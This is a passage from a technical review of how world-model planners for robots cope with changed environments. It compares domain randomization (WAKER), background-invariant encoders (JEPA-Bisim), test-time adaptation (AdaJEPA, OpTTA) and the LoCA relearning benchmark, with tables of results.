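Training only on the most complex environment was worse than sampling environments uniformly, so WAKER's benefit comes from adjusting the mixture of environments rather than from difficulty alone. The benefit also depended on good exploration. When the point robot explored at random, its sorting score was 0.01 with WAKER and 0.00 with uniform sampling.

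Some tests used environments outside the training range. With one more block than in any training environment, the point robot's average score over its tasks was 0.53 with WAKER and 0.33 with uniform sampling. On steeper terrain than in training, the walking robot scored 660 with WAKER and 603 with uniform sampling. On stairs, which were absent from training, the hopping robot did no better with WAKER than with uniform sampling.

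Most of the work of training a model on varied environments comes before deployment. Someone has to choose which properties to vary and build environments that vary them, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with real robots. Data that varies only the colour and number of blocks does not prepare the model for a heavier block.

### Encoders that ignore the background

A designer can train the encoder to discard the background instead of varying it. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) does this with bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they lead to the same rewards and future behaviour. Two images of the same maze position on different backgrounds should then have the same latent state.

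JEPA-Bisim starts from the frozen DINOv2 features that DINO-WM also uses. DINOv2 divides an image into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. A small additional encoder reduces these to 32, giving a latent state $w$, and the predictor works with $w$. Besides the ordinary prediction loss, training uses pairs of recorded states $w$ and $w'$ with actions $a$ and $a'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bisim}} = \Big(\lVert w - w' \rVert - \gamma\,\lVert \mathrm{pred}(w, a) - \mathrm{pred}(w', a') \rVert\Big)^2$$

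The distance between two latent states has to match the discounted distance between their predicted successors. Another loss term prevents collapse by keeping the latent states spread out.

The anti-collapse term also matters for robustness. In the pretrained features, the direction with the most variation mainly describes the background. A standard anti-collapse term requires variation in every direction, so it could preserve the background. After a warm-up period, Toso and colleagues stop requiring variation in the dominant direction, which lets the encoder compress it.

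Each loss is reported as a share of the model's own score on the unmodified background. The table below converts these shares back into success rates. "Randomized" is DINO-WM with varied backgrounds in 40% of its training data. The Push-T models learned from only 1,000 samples, and each score comes from 50 episodes.

| Background | PointMaze, DINO-WM | PointMaze, randomized | PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-Bisim |
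|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 80% | 82% | 78% | 48% | 36% |
| Slight change | 72% | 82% | 80% | 38% | 36% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% | 38% | 36% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% | 14% | 32% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% | 24% | 32% |
| Moving distractors | 78% | 82% | 82% | 12% | 30% |

On PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim scores 30 points higher than plain DINO-WM after the large colour change, a difference of about three and a half standard errors. Its advantage over the model trained with domain randomization is less certain, at 18 points for the large colour change and 14 for the large gradient, and the large gradient was outside the range of backgrounds in that model's training data. Where the randomized backgrounds resembled the test background, domain randomization did at least as well as JEPA-Bisim.

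The comparison on Push-T depends more on how one measures the drop in performance. On average, DINO-WM loses 48% of its score and JEPA-Bisim loses 8%, but JEPA-Bisim's starting score is 12 points lower. DINO-WM still succeeds slightly more often after the two milder changes, and JEPA-Bisim succeeds more often only after the large changes and with distractors. With 50 episodes, the difference in starting scores could be due to chance, but if it is real, JEPA-Bisim's robustness comes with somewhat lower performance in the unchanged environment.

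It is also unclear how much the bisimulation loss contributes. If all the recordings have the same background, they contain no pair of states from which the encoder could learn that two backgrounds are equivalent. Its tolerance of background changes would then have to come largely from the pretrained features, the smaller latent state and the treatment of the dominant direction. Consistent with this, when Toso and colleagues trained the visual encoder from scratch, still with bisimulation, it lost 29% of its score on average.

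The method also omits the reward part of bisimulation, because the recordings contain no rewards. An encoder that keeps only what affects movement may discard something a later goal requires. For example, if two lamps differ in colour but never affect how the robot moves, the encoder could represent both colours the same way, and a planner could not then reach a goal image that shows a particular one. Making the encoder insensitive to the background also does not correct a predictor that has learned the wrong friction.

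### Updating the model during deployment

Test-time adaptation needs no forecast of what will change. AdaJEPA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. The planner makes a plan with the current model, and the agent executes the first five environment steps.
2. The encoder processes the new image, and the agent stores the observed transition, keeping the five most recent.
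3. One gradient step adjusts the model to predict these transitions better.
4. The planner searches again with the updated model.

When the episode ends, the agent restores the original parameters, so nothing it learned carries over to the next task. The loss in step 3 is the ordinary prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}$, averaged over the stored transitions, except that the update treats the target encoding as a constant. This prevents the encoder from reducing the error by moving the target toward the prediction. By default, AdaJEPA updates only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, with the same learning rates as in training. In one set of tests, updating added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each planning decision.

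In the tests with four training shapes, adaptation raised success on unseen shapes from 36% to 52%. On PointMaze, changes in dynamics had only slightly reduced the frozen planner's success, so adaptation had less to recover. With CEM, success rose from 82.0% to 86.7% after the reduction in mass and from 76.0% to 78.7% after the increase in damping, but both gains are within sampling error.

New maze layouts showed a larger effect, but it depended on which layers the agent updated.

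| Planner, unseen layouts | Frozen | Last predictor layer updated | First predictor layer updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 53.3% | 66.0% | 78.7% |
| CEM | 49.3% | 55.3% | 70.7% |

Both adapted versions also updated the end of the encoder. Wang and colleagues suggest that the predictor's first layer is better placed to correct the model's view of which moves are possible, because it is closest to the incoming states and actions. An agent that faces an unknown change cannot tell in advance which layers to update, so the last column shows what adaptation can achieve when the layers are chosen well.

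Adaptation also helps in unchanged environments, particularly when training data are scarce. A model trained on 1,000 trajectories of one shape succeeded on that shape 28.1% of the time when frozen and 60.8% with adaptation. The best frozen model, trained on 64,000 trajectories of four shapes, succeeded on its training shapes 54% of the time. The gain from adaptation after an environment change may therefore come partly from correcting errors the model already had.

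### Why better predictions may not improve the plan

AdaJEPA learns only from the actions that the planner chooses. Suppose the agent can push a block from the left or the right. The model predicts that a push from the left will bring the block 3 cm closer to the goal and a push from the right 1 cm. After the environment changes, the true distances are 2 cm and 5 cm, respectively.

The planner chooses the left push and observes 2 cm. An update then reduces the prediction error on that transition to zero. But the model still predicts only 1 cm for the right push, so the planner keeps choosing the left one and never collects the transition that would correct the mistake. The retraining loop described earlier has the same problem with plans that the model underrates.

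A real network shares parameters between predictions, so correcting the left push also changes the prediction for the right one. That change may be in either direction, because no observed transition determines it. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, trace the problem to work on adaptive control from the 1970s. Their remedy, optimistic test-time adaptation (OpTTA), adds the planner's own cost to the update:

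$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} + \alpha_k\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J(a^{(m)}, \theta)$$

Here $J$ is the predicted distance to the goal along a candidate plan $a^{(m)}$, and the candidates are the 200 from CEM's last round. The update lowers $J$ by changing the model's parameters $\theta$ while keeping the actions fixed, the reverse of normal planning, so that the model predicts the candidates will get closer to the goal.

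In the example, the new term raises the predicted progress of both pushes. The observed transition keeps the left push's prediction near 2 cm, but the agent has no observation of the right push to keep its prediction at 1 cm. Once the right push's prediction exceeds the left's, the planner chooses the right push, and the agent observes 5 cm of progress. If the true distance had been zero, the agent would have wasted one push, and the prediction loss would have lowered the estimate again.

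The weight $\alpha_k$ keeps either term from dominating. At replanning step $k$ out of at most $K$, it is

$$\alpha_k = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{K}}\;\frac{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{plan}} \rVert}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{plan}}$ is the average cost of the candidates. With $\rho = 1$, the planning term pulls on the predictor about half as strongly as the prediction loss a quarter of the way through the episode, and equally strongly at the end. The planning term never changes the encoder, which could otherwise lower the cost simply by moving the encoding of the current image closer to that of the goal.

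OpTTA's update depends on the planner's candidates and cost, so it counts as joint training here, although it happens during deployment and the planner itself does not learn. AdaJEPA is the same procedure with $\alpha_k = 0$, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the planner's signal.

### What the planner's signal adds

Mete and colleagues tested three kinds of world model: LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a model trained with "temporal straightening" to produce straighter latent trajectories. The agent replanned every five environment steps, up to 30 times. The image corruptions were blur, noise, darkening, shifted images and changes in gamma, hue and contrast. In the table, both methods update only the predictor.

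| Model and task | Condition | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | Unmodified | 80.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| | Corrupted images | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | Unmodified | 98.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
| | Corrupted images | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | Unmodified | 93.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| | Corrupted images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
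| DINO-WM, Push-T | Unmodified | 76.7% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| | Corrupted images | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Temporal straightening, Push-T | Unmodified | 68.4% | 81.6% | 91.6% |
| | Corrupted images | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Temporal straightening | Recoloured objects | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| | New block shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| | Maze, changed mass or damping | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |

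AdaJEPA gained an average of 6.9 points over the frozen model across the eight changed settings, and OpTTA gained 13.5. OpTTA also did better than AdaJEPA with a gradient-based planner on Push-T.

However, a higher score after the change does not always mean a smaller drop. On Push-T, corrupted images lowered the frozen LeWorldModel's score by 21.5 points, AdaJEPA's by 26.4 and OpTTA's by 23.5, each relative to its own score on unmodified images. For this model and task, adaptation improved planning in general without making it more robust. Reacher provides much clearer evidence of recovery from the change. The frozen model was already near its maximum there on clean images, and the drop shrank from 45.6 points to 38.5 with AdaJEPA and 29.2 with OpTTA.

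The average for recoloured objects combines very different results. OpTTA raised success from 53.6% to 85.6% with a red agent and from 44.8% to 62.0% with a red anchor, but only from 16.0% to 18.0% with a red block. When the encoder was updated as well, success with a red block was 15.6%. Wang and colleagues also found little benefit from adaptation when the block or anchor turned red, and suspect that the model uses colour to tell these two objects apart. If so, the encoder may assign the block's position to the anchor, and a few gradient steps on the observed transitions are not enough to correct this error.

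For the changes in dynamics, OpTTA raised the success rate from 90.8% to 93.6% with reduced mass and from 80.4% to 84.8% with increased damping. These gains are small for the same reason as AdaJEPA's. Neither method has been tested on a change like the hidden weight in the box-pushing experiment, where the frozen planner failed every time.

Other tests help explain OpTTA's advantage. OpTTA solved more tasks than AdaJEPA, but its prediction error on the agent's own transitions was not consistently lower. On Reacher, it more accurately predicted a successful recorded trajectory that the agent had never followed. On Push-T, the two methods predicted such trajectories about equally well. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the planning term, making the model pessimistic, success on darkened Push-T images fell to 32.7%, below AdaJEPA's 44.7%.

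Part of OpTTA's advantage over AdaJEPA may come from the choice of layers to update. In the same darkened setting, OpTTA scored 76.0% and AdaJEPA 44.7% when both updated the last block of the predictor, but 72.7% and 68.7% when both updated the first block. This reduces the gap from 31 points to 4, which is within sampling error for 150 episodes. On Reacher, AdaJEPA did slightly worse with the first block, so no single choice suits every task. The planner's signal may therefore be useful largely because it makes the update less sensitive to the choice of layers, which is hard to get right in advance.

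Optimism is also risky because it makes the model overrate untested plans by design, and a planner exploits such errors. Applying the planning term to only the candidate plan the model rated best gave 58.7% success on the darkened Push-T images, compared with 76.0% when it was applied to all 200 candidates. New observations can correct an overrated plan, but only after the agent has tried it, and in box-pushing a single bad push might turn the box too far. On TwoRoom, both methods lowered success below the frozen model's, and Mete and colleagues leave the reason open.

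A decision using LeWorldModel took 118 milliseconds with the model frozen, 141 with AdaJEPA and 163 with OpTTA. With DINO-WM's larger latent state, OpTTA raised the time from about 3.0 to 5.2 seconds, though using only the 30 elites reduced it to 3.3.

### Relearning after a local change

The test-time adaptation described above discards its updates after each task. An agent that stays in a changed environment would ideally keep what it learns there and apply it everywhere. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this ability, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

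The environment has two goals at opposite ends. At first, goal 1 gives a reward of 4 and goal 2 gives 2. After the agent learns this task, the reward at goal 1 drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around goal 1 that it cannot leave. The experiment then tests whether the agent heads for goal 2 when it starts outside this zone, where it has received no new data.

An ideal planner should switch to goal 2 as soon as the reward at goal 1 drops from 4 to 1. In a state 12 steps from each goal, with $\gamma = 0.97$, rewards at the goals are discounted by a factor of about 0.69. Goal 1 was therefore worth 2.8 and goal 2 was worth 1.4, but after the change goal 1 is worth only 0.69. The transitions haven't changed, so the planner needs to correct one predicted reward and search again. A model-free agent has to relearn its values or actions across the whole environment.

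In a small grid, van Seijen and colleagues measured how much further training each agent needed once it could move freely again. A method that learned a model and fully recalculated all values from it needed none, even when it learned the model slowly. A method that learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state had a regret of about 1,700 training steps, so the planning method matters as well as the model. Two model-free methods had regrets of about 15,000 and 40,000 steps.

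van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. According to Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, MuZero did not adapt effectively. They attribute this partly to its value function, which learns only from states on the agent's recent trajectories. While MuZero trains near goal 1, its values elsewhere can still reflect the old reward.

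Wan and colleagues used a simpler version of the test, which checks only whether an agent reaches near-optimal returns across the environment after training in the restricted zone. They applied it to PlaNet, which plans at decision time, and DreamerV2, which trains a policy in imagination. The agents controlled a two-joint arm from images, with targets in opposite corners. Both learned the first task, but neither adapted to the second.

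Wan and colleagues inspected DreamerV2's reward predictions and found two causes of failure. PlaNet's predictions were similar. Both agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. When the full buffer was kept after the change, most of its data still showed the old reward at goal 1, so the model kept overestimating the reward there. This harmed both agents even after they could move freely again. When Wan and colleagues instead cleared the buffer at the moment of change, the model learned the new reward at goal 1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so training on one region can overwrite what it learned about another.

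Buffer size is therefore a tradeoff, since a large buffer keeps outdated data and a small one leads to forgetting. Wan and colleagues avoided both problems with a linear model whose features each respond to a small part of the state space. An agent using this model adapted almost optimally on a version of Mountain Car, but a neural-network version of the same algorithm didn't, even with the best settings they found.

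Later remedies address the conflict more directly. Local forgetting, proposed in 2023, removes old transitions from the buffer only if they are near newly observed ones. Partial models, proposed in 2024, assign different parts of the environment to different models, so new data from one part does not overwrite what was learned about the others. Both suit changes confined to one region. If friction changed everywhere but the agent had revisited only one corner, the old transitions from the other corners would stay in the buffer even though they were now wrong.

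The failures of MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2020 to 2022 and do not show how newer agents would do. A goal-image planner such as LeWorldModel would also need a different test, because it has no learned reward to correct. A comparable test would block a door, let the model train only near it, and then start the agent in a distant room.

### How the remedies compare with joint training

The remedies differ in what the designer must do before the change and what the agent must do after it. The last two rows of the table show joint training before deployment.

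| Remedy | What the designer must anticipate | Data needed from the changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, WAKER | Which properties may change and how far | None |
| JEPA-Bisim | That the change affects only irrelevant appearance | None |
| AdaJEPA, OpTTA | Little, though the best layers to update vary | Transitions from the current attempt, without rewards |
| Relearning, as in LoCA | When to discard old data | Transitions and rewards from the changed region |
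| Worst-case training (RAMBO, ROMBRL) | The size of the change, as a limit on the model's deviation | None |
| Decision-based training (MuZero, OMD) | Which decisions will matter after the change | None |

If the designer knows what may change, domain randomization uses that knowledge more directly than worst-case training does. Training with ten levels of friction prepares the model for different friction, whereas worst-case training also has to cover many unrelated changes. ROMBRL's resistance to added noise shows, however, that worst-case training can help without a list of likely changes.

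Adaptation is most useful when the change is hard to foresee and early mistakes are harmless. In a maze, a wrong first move wastes a little time but gives the agent a transition it can use to correct the model. If the first mistake ends the task, the agent needs a remedy that is in place before it acts.

Training on more varied data before deployment can also make adaptation more effective. In the experiment with 16,000 trajectories, adaptation reached 52% on unseen shapes after training on four shapes and 46% after training on one.

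The experiments on WAKER, JEPA-Bisim, AdaJEPA and OpTTA did not include a model trained jointly with its planner before deployment. Wang and colleagues discuss *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* but did not test its retrained models in their changed environments. The LoCA tests did include a jointly trained agent, MuZero, which failed, as did PlaNet and DreamerV2. But MuZero was tested on a different task from the other two, and its main suspected fault was in its value function.

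The comparison between AdaJEPA and OpTTA comes closest to isolating the effect of training the model and planner together, because the two methods differ only in whether they use the planner's signal. Using it gave better results in most of the changed settings, but both methods learn from the changed environment. A zero-shot version would train one copy of a model for prediction and another with the planner's cost added, freeze both, and then change the block's colour or friction.
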